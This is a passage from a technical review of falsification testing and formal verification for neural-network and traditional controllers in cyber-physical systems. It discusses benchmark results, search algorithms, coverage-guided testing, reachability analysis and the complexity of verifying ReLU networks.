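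Much of the difference in search time came from how long each simulation took, rather than from how hard the violations were to find. With the Nelder–Mead algorithm, a successful search took 637 s for the traditional controller and 10.6 s for the PPO controller, a ratio of 60. But the search needed 75 simulations for the traditional controller and 11 for PPO, a ratio of only about 7. Each simulation took about 8.4 s for the traditional controller and 1 s for PPO. The traditional controller uses MPC, which is slow to simulate because it optimises at every step.

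For a controller that never fails, the time each simulation takes matters more than the time to a violation. A full search of 300 simulations would take about 42 minutes with the MPC controller and 5 minutes with a network of similar speed. The learned controller is therefore faster to test to the same depth in this system. That conclusion does not extend to comparisons with PID, which is also very quick to simulate.

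Another drawback of comparing tools by clock time is that the result depends on the computer. The yearly ARCH competition for falsification tools therefore reports the number of simulations, as *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains. Participants run their tools on their own machines, and simulation is usually the most computationally demanding part of the work.

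### The experiments of Yusuf and Gaaloul

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reported a more striking difference. They studied eight of the nine systems from Song and colleagues' benchmark, but limited their searches to fuel control, the wind turbine and the steam condenser because of the computation required. These three systems have eight requirements: three for fuel control, four for the turbine and one for the condenser. They used S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing to run 30 searches per requirement, each with at most 300 simulations.

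In the main experiment, the learned controllers were trained with DDPG. On average, the searches found a violation in 26.25 of 30 runs for the traditional models and 18.25 of 30 for the learned ones. Another experiment tested four RL algorithms on the condenser alone.

| Condenser controller | Searches that found a violation (of 30) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 30 | 0.2 s |
| A2C | 29 | 70.2 s |
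| DDPG | 26 | 59.4 s |
| TD3 | 25 | 80.4 s |
| PPO | 24 | 85.6 s |

The average for the four learned controllers is 73.9 s, about 370 times as long as for PID. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that the tool is less effective on learned controllers, that these controllers trade reliability for adaptability, and that they need verification methods better suited to them. They suggest that the learned models' greater complexity is the cause. But S-TaLiRo works only with a model's inputs and outputs, so extra blocks inside the model could hinder the search only by making the system's behaviour more complicated or each simulation slower.

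### What the 0.2 seconds measure

In Song and colleagues' results, S-TaLiRo also took 0.2 s to falsify the condenser's PID controller, which failed in the first simulation, so no further search was needed. The two studies used different computers and somewhat different requirements, but the matching times suggest that 0.2 s is the time it takes to simulate the condenser once.

This figure measures the time taken to find a fault, which is only part of the work of assurance. After a search finds a fault in 0.2 s, the engineers still have to find the cause, retune or replace the controller, and test the new version, which may use the entire budget if no violation turns up. If a search takes 70 s to find a fault in a learned controller, they have the same work left to do and start it about a minute later.

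The learned controllers' times are also hard to interpret. At 0.2 s per simulation, the full budget of 300 simulations would take 60 s, which is close to the averages in the table. Perhaps the searches used most of their budget before finding a violation. Or perhaps the learned models take longer to simulate, in which case the violations may have appeared quite early. Yusuf and Gaaloul give no simulation counts that would settle this, and they don't say whether the averages include failed searches.

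### The missing violations

The totals suggest that searches on learned controllers succeed no less reliably, despite averaging 18.25 successes per requirement against 26.25 for traditional controllers. Over eight requirements, those averages give 146 successful searches for the learned controllers and 210 for the traditional ones.

Yusuf and Gaaloul state that S-TaLiRo falsified seven of the eight requirements for the traditional controllers and five for the learned ones. Each requirement had 30 searches, so the 210 successes on the traditional controllers mean that every search on those seven requirements must have succeeded. On the five requirements falsified for the learned controllers, 146 of 150 searches succeeded, or 97%. Nearly all of the gap between the two kinds of controller therefore comes from the two requirements that S-TaLiRo falsified for the traditional controllers but not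 for the learned ones.

One of the paper's tables gives different counts, with eight falsified requirements for the traditional controllers and six for the learned ones. By those counts, searches on the falsified requirements would have succeeded 88% of the time for the traditional controllers and 81% for the learned ones. That difference is slightly larger, but two requirements on which every search failed would still account for most of the overall gap.

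We can't tell from the experiment whether the learned controllers met those requirements or simulated annealing missed the violations. A miss is a serious possibility, because in Song and colleagues' fuel control tests the same tool and algorithm missed violations that Breach easily found in two learned controllers. But those controllers were trained with PPO and A2C. Yusuf and Gaaloul used DDPG in their main experiment, and none of Song and colleagues' four algorithms found a violation in the DDPG fuel controller.

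### The condenser under different requirements

The two studies also disagree about the learned condenser controllers, even though Yusuf and Gaaloul took their models from the earlier benchmark. Song and colleagues' searches never falsified the controllers trained with DDPG, PPO and A2C, while Yusuf and Gaaloul's searches falsified controllers trained with the same algorithms in at least 80% of attempts.

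The requirements differed, however. Song and colleagues allowed the pressure to deviate from its target by up to 0.5 in either direction, a band 1.0 wide. Yusuf and Gaaloul required it to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. A controller that lets the pressure swing 0.3 to either side of its target, a range of 0.6, would meet the first requirement but not the second. The difference was much larger for fuel control, where Song and colleagues allowed the air-to-fuel ratio to deviate by 20% and Yusuf and Gaaloul by 0.8% or less, although over a different part of the run.

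A neural network can meet the narrow pressure requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results of the ARCH falsification competition, which includes a condenser controlled by a different network. The pressure must again stay between 87 and 87.5 over the same five seconds. No tool that attempted the problem found a violation, although most had up to 1,500 simulations per search. The steam flow varies only between 3.99 and 4.01, so the test may be fairly easy to pass. Still, learned condenser controllers have now failed nearly always or never, depending on the network, the requirement and the inputs, so knowing only that a condenser controller is learned is of little help in predicting whether it will fail.

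### The defence of the comparison

Yusuf and Gaaloul address the concern that their results may reflect S-TaLiRo rather than the controllers. They say they compared models, not tools, because they ran S-TaLiRo on both versions of each system. They add that S-TaLiRo has done well in earlier research and in the ARCH competition.

This defence has some force, because keeping the plant and the tool the same rules out several trivial explanations, such as one plant being easier than the other. It does not rule out differences in the quality of the controllers. If one controller violates its requirement on almost every input and another on one input in a thousand, any tool will falsify the first one sooner, whichever of them is a neural network. Using one tool on both versions also doesn't make the test neutral, because a tool can suit one controller and not the other, as the fuel control results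 show.

A good competition record also offers limited reassurance. One requirement in Khandait and colleagues' report is that a traditional automatic gearbox must keep the car below a speed of 120 for 20 s. Random search found no violation in ten attempts, and neither did ARIsTEO or ATheNA, two tools that use S-TaLiRo. CRLFal, which trains an RL agent to choose the inputs, found one in all ten of its attempts, after an average of 31 simulations. A search can therefore miss a violation that is easy to find by another method, in a traditional controller too. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because no tool has a definite advantage over all the others.

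Yusuf and Gaaloul's next study, *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (2026), examines the internal structure of 62 models. They have not yet settled the matter with a larger experiment. Song and colleagues tested controllers that combine a traditional controller with a learned one, some of which resisted falsification better than the traditional controller alone.

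### A fairer comparison

To find out whether faults are harder to detect in learned controllers than in traditional ones, researchers would need controllers whose faults they already know. They could take a traditional and a learned controller that both appear to meet the requirement and plant the same fault in each. In cruise control, for example, a small piece of code could cancel the braking command whenever the closing speed is between 7.0 and 7.2 m/s. If a search then found no violation, the researchers would know that it had missed one.

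The planted faults would also need to be the same size, measured by the share of inputs that lead to a violation. The same code may be harmless in a controller that rarely reaches that closing speed and dangerous in one that often does. With 300 random simulations, the chance of finding a violation is 95% if one input in a hundred leads to one, but only 26% if one in a thousand does. A good search algorithm should beat this random baseline for each controller. If the algorithms beat it by a wide margin on traditional controllers and barely at all on learned ones, that would be evidence that learning makes faults harder to find.

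Khandait and colleagues' report includes something close to this idea. Five of its problems are artificial systems that a program generated to match a known formula, which gives the organisers more control over what a search should find. But these systems were not designed as pairs of traditional and learned controllers, and planted faults may differ from those that training or poor tuning produces.

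Natural faults need a different kind of matching. Suppose that one cruise controller always leaves at least 6 m more than the safe distance, while another sometimes leaves only 1 m more. The second is closer to a violation, so its requirement is easier to falsify after any small change to the car or the road. Researchers could tighten the first controller's requirement by 5 m to give both the same robustness margin. They would first have to estimate these margins, preferably with a method other than the search under test. Large random samples would work but can be slow. For the lane-keeping MPC controller, 100,000 simulations at 8.4 s each would take nearly ten days on one computer.

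Several tools should then search both controllers, and the results should show each algorithm separately. Adding the results together, as in the table of nine systems above, can hide a reversal like the one in fuel control. Replaying every violation in an independent program would also help. When Khandait and colleagues did this in the competition, they could not confirm some of the violations that one tool had reported, because that tool ignores what happens between its sampling points.

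Finally, the published times should include failed searches. Song and colleagues and the ARCH competition both average only over successful ones. In the cruise control results below, the last column divides all the simulations from the 30 Nelder–Mead searches, including 300 for each failed search, by the number of violations found.

| Cruise controller | Successful searches (of 30) | Simulations per successful search | Simulations per violation, with failures |
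|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 3 | 188 | 2,888 |
| DDPG | 1 | 144 | 8,844 |
| TD3 | 25 | 108 | 168 |

By the usual average, which leaves out failed searches, the DDPG controller seems easier to falsify than the traditional one. When failed searches are included, finding a violation takes about three times as many simulations with the DDPG controller as with the traditional one. The DDPG figure is very rough because only one search succeeded, but it is less misleading than the usual average of 144.

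When no search finds a violation, there is no average to report, but researchers can still estimate what share of the possible inputs would violate the requirement. Part-X, an algorithm in a Python version of S-TaLiRo, does this by dividing the inputs into regions, running more simulations where a violation seems likely, and calculating bounds on the share. For the competition's neural network condenser, with inputs in the prescribed format, Khandait and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.0027% at 95% confidence. The bound is weaker than a proof because it depends on a statistical model of how the robustness value varies between the tested inputs. But it does show how much confidence the tests provide, and researchers could calculate it in the same way for a PID controller and a network.

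## Can testing methods be adapted to neural network controllers?

Song and colleagues took the failed searches on learned controllers as a reason to develop testing methods specifically for neural networks. Researchers have since built several such methods, which generally find more violations than older tools do. It is less clear whether they narrow the gap between learned and traditional controllers, because they may also improve searches on traditional controllers, and most of the experiments included only learned ones.

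### How a search gets stuck

A search algorithm needs the test input as a short list of numbers. In the ARCH competition's gearbox problem, the car's speed must stay below 120 for 20 s. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the input for this problem with seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 s. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6, a robustness value of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which violates the requirement.

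Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, describe how simulated annealing moves through such lists. Starting from a random input, the algorithm always keeps a small change that lowers the robustness value, and it keeps one that raises the value by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that it gradually lowers. It accepts a rise of 2 with a probability of 37% when T is 2, but only 2% when T is 0.5. After a fixed number of steps, the search restarts from another random input.

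This works only if differences in robustness between neighbouring inputs help the search find a violation. On a plateau, Δ is always zero, so the algorithm accepts every change and moves at random. Some of the gearbox requirements concern the selected gear, which is a whole number, so their robustness values stay at fixed levels such as 0.5. On a jagged landscape, the values differ, but the differences are a poor guide to where a violation lies.

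That gearbox has a traditional controller, so plateaus aren't unique to neural networks. But a neural network does much more computation between measurement and command, and a black-box search ignores that computation. The search ranks two inputs with a robustness value of 4 equally, even if one of them activated part of the network that no earlier test had reached.

### Coverage of neuron activity

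Programmers often measure which lines of a program their tests have run, then write tests for the rest. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues adapted this idea to neural network controllers in *FalsifAI* (2023), counting neurons instead of lines. A controller evaluates its network many times in one simulation, so their eight coverage criteria account for time. Under the simplest criterion, a neuron is covered once its output exceeds a threshold. Others require the output to stay above that threshold for a set period, or to rise or fall by a minimum amount within an interval.

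*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes the search as two nested loops. The outer loop takes an input from a queue, and the inner loop makes small changes to that input to lower its robustness value. Inputs that increase coverage join the queue, so later searches start from behaviour that earlier tests had not reached.

Zhang and colleagues tested 18 networks on cruise control, fuel control and a power converter, against six requirements. FalsifAI clearly outperformed two established tools. Overall, its neuron criteria guided the testing better than a measure of how evenly the tests covered the possible inputs, but not in every case. Part of the benefit therefore comes from spreading the tests out, which should also help with a PID controller. The study didn't test this, because it included only neural networks.

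### Searching with a simplified model

Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, use a statistical model of the whole system to decide where to search. They first simulate 20,000 random inputs, compress each recorded state to three numbers and divide the range of each number into ten intervals. This gives a grid of up to 1,000 cells, some of which they split further. The model records how often the system moves from one cell to another under each command, and which cells are dangerous because they contain states at or near a violation. During a search, *Mosaic* looks up the cell the system occupies after 5 s. If the model gives more than an 80% chance of reaching a dangerous cell within ten steps, *Mosaic* queues the input for closer searching.

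Mosaic did best on 13 of 16 problems, which covered nine networks in cruise control, fuel control and a chemical reactor. The most informative comparison is with a version that fills the queue with random inputs without using the model. In the published results, three pairs of average times and simulation counts appear twice, under different methods and requirements, so some entries are probably copying errors. The table below covers four cruise control problems unaffected by these duplicates, with two networks and two requirements.

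| Method | Searches that found a violation (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Random inputs | 7 |
| Breach | 25 |
| Mosaic with a random queue | 56 |
| Mosaic | 67 |

About three quarters of the improvement over Breach came without the model, and the remaining difference, between 56 and 67, could be due to chance. Building the model also took 20,000 simulations, enough for about 67 full searches of the kind that Song and colleagues ran. Random inputs alone violated the first requirement in both networks, usually within 100 simulations when they succeeded, so the runs used to build the model very likely contained violations already. The model may still be worthwhile for an engineer who wants to find many different violations. Xie and colleagues ran these searches only on learned controllers.

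Shi and colleagues simplify only the controller. Their tool, Synthify, fits a small program made of one or a few linear controllers to the network's behaviour and uses it in place of the network during the search. On eight learned systems, its success rate was 83.5% higher than Ψ-TaLiRo's (the Python version of S-TaLiRo), and it found a single violation 12.8 times as fast. Much of this gain comes from faster simulation, since networks can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear controllers. The same approach might help with MPC, which is also slow to simulate, but they did not try it on traditional controllers.

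### Gradients through the network

A search can also use the network's derivatives. Suppose the next state is f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u = π(x) is the network's command and w is an outside input, such as the lead car's acceleration. If an engineer changes one number p in the test input, the state's sensitivity S to that change develops from step to step as

new S = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) · S + ∂f/∂w · ∂w/∂p.

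The term ∂π/∂x measures how strongly the network's command reacts to the state. For an "always" requirement, the search tracks S up to the moment when the margin is smallest, then changes the input in the direction that shrinks that margin. Suppose the smallest margin is 2 m, and each extra 1 m/s² of braking by the lead car reduces it by 0.8 m. If the effect stays proportional, slightly more than 2.5 m/s² of extra braking should cause a violation. This calculation gives the separate effects of ten input values from one run, whereas a black-box search would need ten extra simulations to measure them.

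Gradients are zero on plateaus and can lead a search to the nearest local minimum, so neither problem goes away. They can also jump when the worst moment changes, which is one reason researchers have proposed smoother versions of the robustness value. The method needs a plant model with usable derivatives, and many industrial models contain switches or hidden parts. It also works for PID controllers, which have much simpler derivatives than neural networks. Khandait and colleagues took the neural condenser in their competition from work by Yaghoubi and Fainekos on "gray-box" testing, which uses some of a system's internals in this way.

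### Language models as test designers

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* replaces the search algorithm with a language model. The prompt gives the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten tests with their robustness values, outputs and worst moments. The model, GPT-5 mini in the main experiment, proposes one input, and the simulator runs it. In the gearbox problem, the model can infer that full throttle and no braking make the car go fastest, so its first test violates the requirement. When a smaller model received only unnamed numbers, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations and failed in one of ten attempts. Adding the requirement and the names cut the average to 1.4, with no failures.

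The language model ranked first, sometimes jointly, on 13 of 17 requirements for traditional controllers but on only one of four for neural networks. It ran at most 100 simulations per search, against 1,500 for the competition's tools. One of the neural networks keeps a magnet floating at a chosen height. The language model found a violation of that network's main requirement in one of ten attempts, while random inputs found one every time, after an average of 38.6 simulations. If anything, this method widened the gap between the two kinds of controller. The type of controller may not explain the whole difference, though, because the problems also differ in their plants, and a name like "throttle" gives a language model a better clue than "reference position" does.

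### Competition results for neural networks

The 2026 competition included the magnet controller with two versions of this requirement. After an error, the magnet must settle to within 0.005 plus either 3% or 4% of the reference position. The table shows how many of ten searches succeeded with the prescribed input format and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful searches. GLLMPro is another tool based on a language model, GPT-5. ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of a requirement with numerical optimisation.

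| Tool | 3% tolerance | 4% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 10 (277) | 4 (358) |
| ForeSee | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (76) | 0 |
| GLLMPro | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |

A slightly looser tolerance made the same network much harder to falsify for every tool except GLLMPro. Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because it split 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements. GLLMPro's success suggests that the earlier language model failed partly because its budget of 100 simulations was too small.

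No tool that attempted the neural condenser in 2026 found a violation. FReaK did not enter that year, but in 2025 it found one in all ten of its attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK fits a linear model with extra variables to recorded runs, calculates which input brings that model closest to a violation, and tries the input on the original system. It was the best competition tool in 2025 on all four neural network requirements and on 16 of the 17 others, and it succeeded in every attempt on those 20. Its averages ranged from 2 to 192 simulations for the neural networks and from 1 to 177 for the traditional controllers. These results are the best evidence here that a good general search can handle both kinds of controller without looking inside the network, although the neural and traditional controllers are not matched pairs.

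The condenser results also give reason for caution about statistical bounds. When teams could choose the shape of the inputs, Part-X reported an upper bound of zero on the share of inputs that violate the requirement, yet FReaK had found violations. The two tools may have used different input shapes, in which case Part-X's bound did not cover the inputs that FReaK tried.

All these tests describe the input with a few numbers, which doesn't suit a car that steers by camera. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, treat the whole environment as the input. Their search changes the environment locally and re-simulates only the part of the run each change affects. It outperformed the alternatives on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural network controller. The search treats the controller as a black box, so it could also test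 traditional controllers.

### Training on the violations

Engineers can also add the violations they find to a network's training. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, did this for a simulated ship that must give way to another. If a risk of collision lasts 60 s, the ship must turn by at least 20° within the next 75 s. In every training iteration, a search algorithm creates 16 encounters and adjusts the other ship's movements to make the current policy break the rules, while keeping the other ship within them. These encounters go into a pool of 1,024, from which the policy trains.

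The team compared ordinary training on random encounters with training that used each of three search algorithms.

| Result | Ordinary training | Training on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, random encounters | 75% | 44–47% |
| Broke a rule, random encounters | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Broke a rule, adversarial encounters | 42% | 13% |

On random encounters, rule-breaking fell only slightly, partly because the new policies entered more situations in which a give-way rule applied. Within those situations, compliance rose from 78% to about 90%. However, the share of runs that reached the goal fell sharply. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal, since the new policies make wider evasive turns. Some ships may have run out of time, because they had to cover about 10 km in 20 simulated minutes, which takes 17 minutes even at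 the top of the preferred speed range. The improvement on adversarial encounters is large, but the test favoured the new policies because its encounters came from their own training pools.

The searches can require a lot of simulation. Each can use up to 320 simulations of up to 80 time steps, so one training iteration can require 5,120 simulations. At that rate, about 50 iterations of searching would use as many time steps as all of ordinary training, which takes 20 million. Searches stop early when they find a violation, so they use fewer simulations at first, but the number should rise as the policy improves and violations become rarer. All the policies received 20 million training steps, not counting the searches, so the comparison doesn't show whether ordinary training with the same total amount of simulation would have done as well.

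Müller and colleagues argue that traditional controllers are difficult to adapt directly from such violations. This is true of changing the control law, but an automatic search over a few gains, like the one Kunapuli and colleagues used for drones, could include the violating runs in its score. For either kind of controller, the final test should use a different search algorithm from the one used in training, since the controller may have learned to avoid only the violations that first algorithm tends to find.

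## Why is a neural network controller harder to prove safe?

The difference between a simple traditional controller and a neural network is clearer in proofs than in testing. Even an example with one state variable and two neurons shows much of it.

### A proof for a linear controller

Suppose that a plant has a single state x, its deviation from a target, and that it follows

x⁺ = 1.2x + u,

where u is the command and x⁺ is the state one step later. Without control, x grows by 20% at every step. With the linear controller u = −0.7x, the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. The function x² then shrinks to a quarter of its value at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function and the state must approach the target. This short proof covers every starting state and unlimited time.

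With more state variables, a plain sum of squares may not work. Take a car that follows another at a fixed distance and adjusts its acceleration once a second, using the gains of 0.1 and 0.5 from the earlier LQR example. Let e be the gap minus the desired gap, and v the lead car's speed minus the following car's. If the lead car holds its speed, then approximately

e⁺ = e + v and v⁺ = −0.1e + 0.5v.

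From e = 0 and v = 1, the next state is e = 1 and v = 0.5, so e² + v² rises from 1 to 1.25 even though the loop is stable. The weighted function 4e² + 10ev + 20v² works because it is positive everywhere except at the target and falls by 0.8e² + 6v² at every step. In this case, it falls from 20 to 14.

Engineers don't have to guess these weights. For a plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu and a controller u = −Kx, the loop is x⁺ = Mx with M = A − BK. The proof needs a symmetric matrix P such that xᵀPx is positive for every x other than zero and

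MᵀPM − P < 0,

which means that xᵀPx falls at every step. This is a Lyapunov matrix inequality. To solve it, the engineer replaces the zero with −Q, where Q is any matrix that makes xᵀQx positive, and the inequality becomes a set of linear equations for the entries of P. If the loop is stable, the equations have a suitable solution, and if it is unstable they don't, so the calculation always gives a verdict. Standard algorithms take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling that number means about eight times the work.

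### The same control law as a neural network

A neural network can represent exactly the same controller. A common type of neuron is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of them are enough:

u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, only the first neuron is active, and u = −0.7x. When x is negative, only the second is active, and u = 0.7·(−x), which is again −0.7x. Sälzer and Lange (2022) use the same rewriting in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* to replace any linear node in a network with two ReLU neurons.

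Now suppose a tool has to bound x⁺ for x between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the range of each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.7 and 0.7. The term 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding the two ranges puts x⁺ between −1.9 and 1.9, although its true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The range for u is correct, but the addition allows for x = 1 together with u = 0.7, a command the controller gives only when x = −1.

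The linear case is easy because algebra combines 1.2x and −0.7x before the tool computes a range. If the tool added the ranges of the two terms separately, interval arithmetic would do just as badly on the linear controller as on the network. In the network, ReLU(x) is not a fixed multiple of x over the whole range, so the tool can't combine the terms directly.

To find the exact range, the tool has to split the inputs at x = 0 and keep track of the linear relation between x and u within each half. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so x⁺ = 0.5x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The other half gives −0.5 to 0, so the full range is −0.5 to 0.5. If the tool splits the inputs but ignores the relation between x and u, interval arithmetic on the positive half still gives −0.7 to 1.2.

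### The number of cases

Each ReLU neuron can be active or inactive, so a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ activity patterns, and the network is linear within each one. The cruise control network in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report has 100 neurons and therefore up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. A proof that covers 5 s in steps of 0.1 s involves 50 evaluations of the network, which together contain 5,000 neurons.

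Most of these patterns can never occur. In the two-neuron example, no input makes both neurons active. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), the number of linear regions in a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons grows no faster than n^(L·d). With two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, the neurons' boundaries are 20 lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 211 regions, compared with about a million on–off patterns. A small, shallow controller with few inputs may therefore be quite manageable. The bound rises quickly with depth, however, and for three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, n^(L·d) is 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹.

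### What NP-completeness means here

Sälzer and Lange study the problem of deciding whether any allowed input to a ReLU network produces a target output. One set of linear inequalities defines the allowed inputs, and another defines the target outputs. If the target outputs are the unsafe ones, the network is safe exactly when no such input exists.

This problem is NP-complete. Given the right evidence, a computer can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time, but no algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Katz and colleagues claimed this result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

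The evidence for a "yes" can be a list of which neurons are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, so finding a suitable input is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The whole problem therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that verification is a linear program from the start for networks without nonlinear neurons.

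To show that the problem is hard, Sälzer and Lange translate logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. For the clause "A or B or not C", the network has a neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Two more neurons per variable compute

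ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½),

which is the distance of a from ½. For inputs between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The network adds these terms for all variables and subtracts the clause neurons. With n variables, the output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. To prove that the output stays below n/2 is therefore to prove that the puzzle has no solution, which is a famously hard task in general. The network needs only one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes that it is also hard to prove that such a network's output stays below a given threshold over any set of inputs that contains an open region.

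NP-completeness describes how the work grows for the hardest networks, not how long a proof takes for a particular controller. Training for cruise control is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a logic puzzle. Such an encoding also needs one input for every variable in the puzzle, and many controllers have only a few inputs. When the number of inputs and layers is fixed, checking every linear region takes polynomial time, although the exponent can be large. Froese and colleagues show that this approach is essentially the best possible in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how hard such puzzles are. They also show that if the number of layers can grow, deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard even with a single input.

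*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not generally make hard networks easy to verify, as it would if their difficulty depended on rare coincidences among the weights. In a network built from a puzzle with m clauses, the margin that separates safe from unsafe grows in proportion to m. The total effect of noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight grows more slowly, so the noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). A method that verified every noisy network quickly on average would therefore also solve the puzzles quickly. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

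Experience with real tools also suggests that worst-case theory is a poor guide to practice. In their survey, Tran and Xiang describe an early method that could handle at most 20 hidden neurons and a later tool, AI2, that could handle up to 50,000. AI2 uses approximations, so it can fail to prove a true property. Both figures are for networks without a plant.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

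Many tools avoid going through every pattern by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one of the leading tools does this. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number h, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − ℓ)/(h − ℓ),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign, the neuron is already linear and the bound is exact.

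The tool starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines. In the two-neuron example, an upper bound on x⁺ requires the lower line for ReLU(x), which has a negative weight, and the upper line for ReLU(−x), which has a positive one. With α = 1, this gives

x⁺ ≤ 1.2x − 0.7x + 0.7(0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.15x + 0.35.

The largest value is 0.5, at x = 1. By symmetry the lower bound is −0.5, so the tool gets the exact range without splitting anything. The bound is exact because x stays in the formula until the end, which lets the terms cancel as they did for the linear controller. A slope of α = 0 would give a wider range, −1.2 to 1.2, but the tool can adjust such slopes automatically. One pass through a network takes about as long as computing a gradient.

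In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave some error, so the tool uses branch-and-bound. It keeps a list of boxes, each of which gives a range for every input. For each box, it computes a bound and discards the box if the bound proves the requirement. Otherwise it splits the box in two and adds both halves to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. The tool also looks for violations along the way. If it reaches its time limit before finding a violation or completing the proof, the result is inconclusive.

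Suppose that x⁺ in the example must stay between −0.6 and 0.6, and that the tool uses α = 0. The first range it computes, −1.2 to 1.2, is too wide to prove this. A cut at x = 0 completes the proof, because neither neuron changes sign within either half and both bounds become exact. A cut elsewhere would leave one piece in which the neurons still change sign, but the error would be smaller. The upper line is at most a quarter of the width of the neuron's input range above the ReLU, so halving that range halves the largest possible error.

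The drawback is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting the range of every variable into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables and a million for six. Graphics processors help, since they can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, according to Li and colleagues. The tool can also use a rule to choose which variable to cut. One such rule multiplies each variable's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then cuts the variable with the largest product. A variable with a range of 0.5 and a coefficient of 1 scores 0.5, so the tool cuts it before one with a range of 2 and a coefficient of 0.1, which scores 0.2. Such rules often reduce the number of boxes, but the worst case remains exponential.

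### Errors that grow over time

A safety proof for a control loop has to cover many steps, and an over-approximation at one step becomes the starting set for the next. With interval arithmetic, the range of ±1.9 in the example grows to ±3.6 after two steps and ±613 after ten, while the true range after ten steps is about ±0.001. If x had to stay between −2 and 2, the method would fail to prove it at the second step, even though the controller halves the deviation at every step.

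Boxes cause a further error when a set of states rotates. Suppose a plant with two state variables turns every state by 45° around the target at each step. A square of starting states becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around that diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This plant is linear and has no controller, so neural networks are not the only source of the problem.

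*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a tool, CLIPPER, that uses two methods to limit such errors. By default it computes a new box at every step, which is quick but discards the relations between variables and between steps. If a box is too large to prove the requirement, CLIPPER repeats the calculation with linear bounds written in terms of the original starting state. The results are still boxes, which the researchers suspect is why CORA gave tighter results on problems in which a vehicle turns.

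CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. The square above is a zonotope with two vectors. To rotate it, the tool rotates the vectors, which introduces no error. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can represent curved sets. For example, it can represent the curve formed by the points (a, a²) for a between −1 and 1, whereas the smallest box around that curve is a full rectangle.

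Taylor models, used in tools such as POLAR, consist of a polynomial and a small interval that bounds the remaining error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x equals x − x³/6 to within 0.0003. If a later step computes x − sin x, the x terms cancel and the result lies within about ±0.021, whereas interval arithmetic would give ±0.98. Both representations need more computation as terms accumulate over time and across neurons. Tools simplify them to limit this computation, which brings back some of the error.

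The balance between time and precision also depends on the plant. In one test, Akinwande and colleagues kept the neural network the same and changed only how their tool bounded the motion of a simple vehicle. More careful bounds made the computed set of states 3.3 times smaller by volume after 15 steps, but the computation took 7 times as long.

### Traditional controllers that are hard to verify

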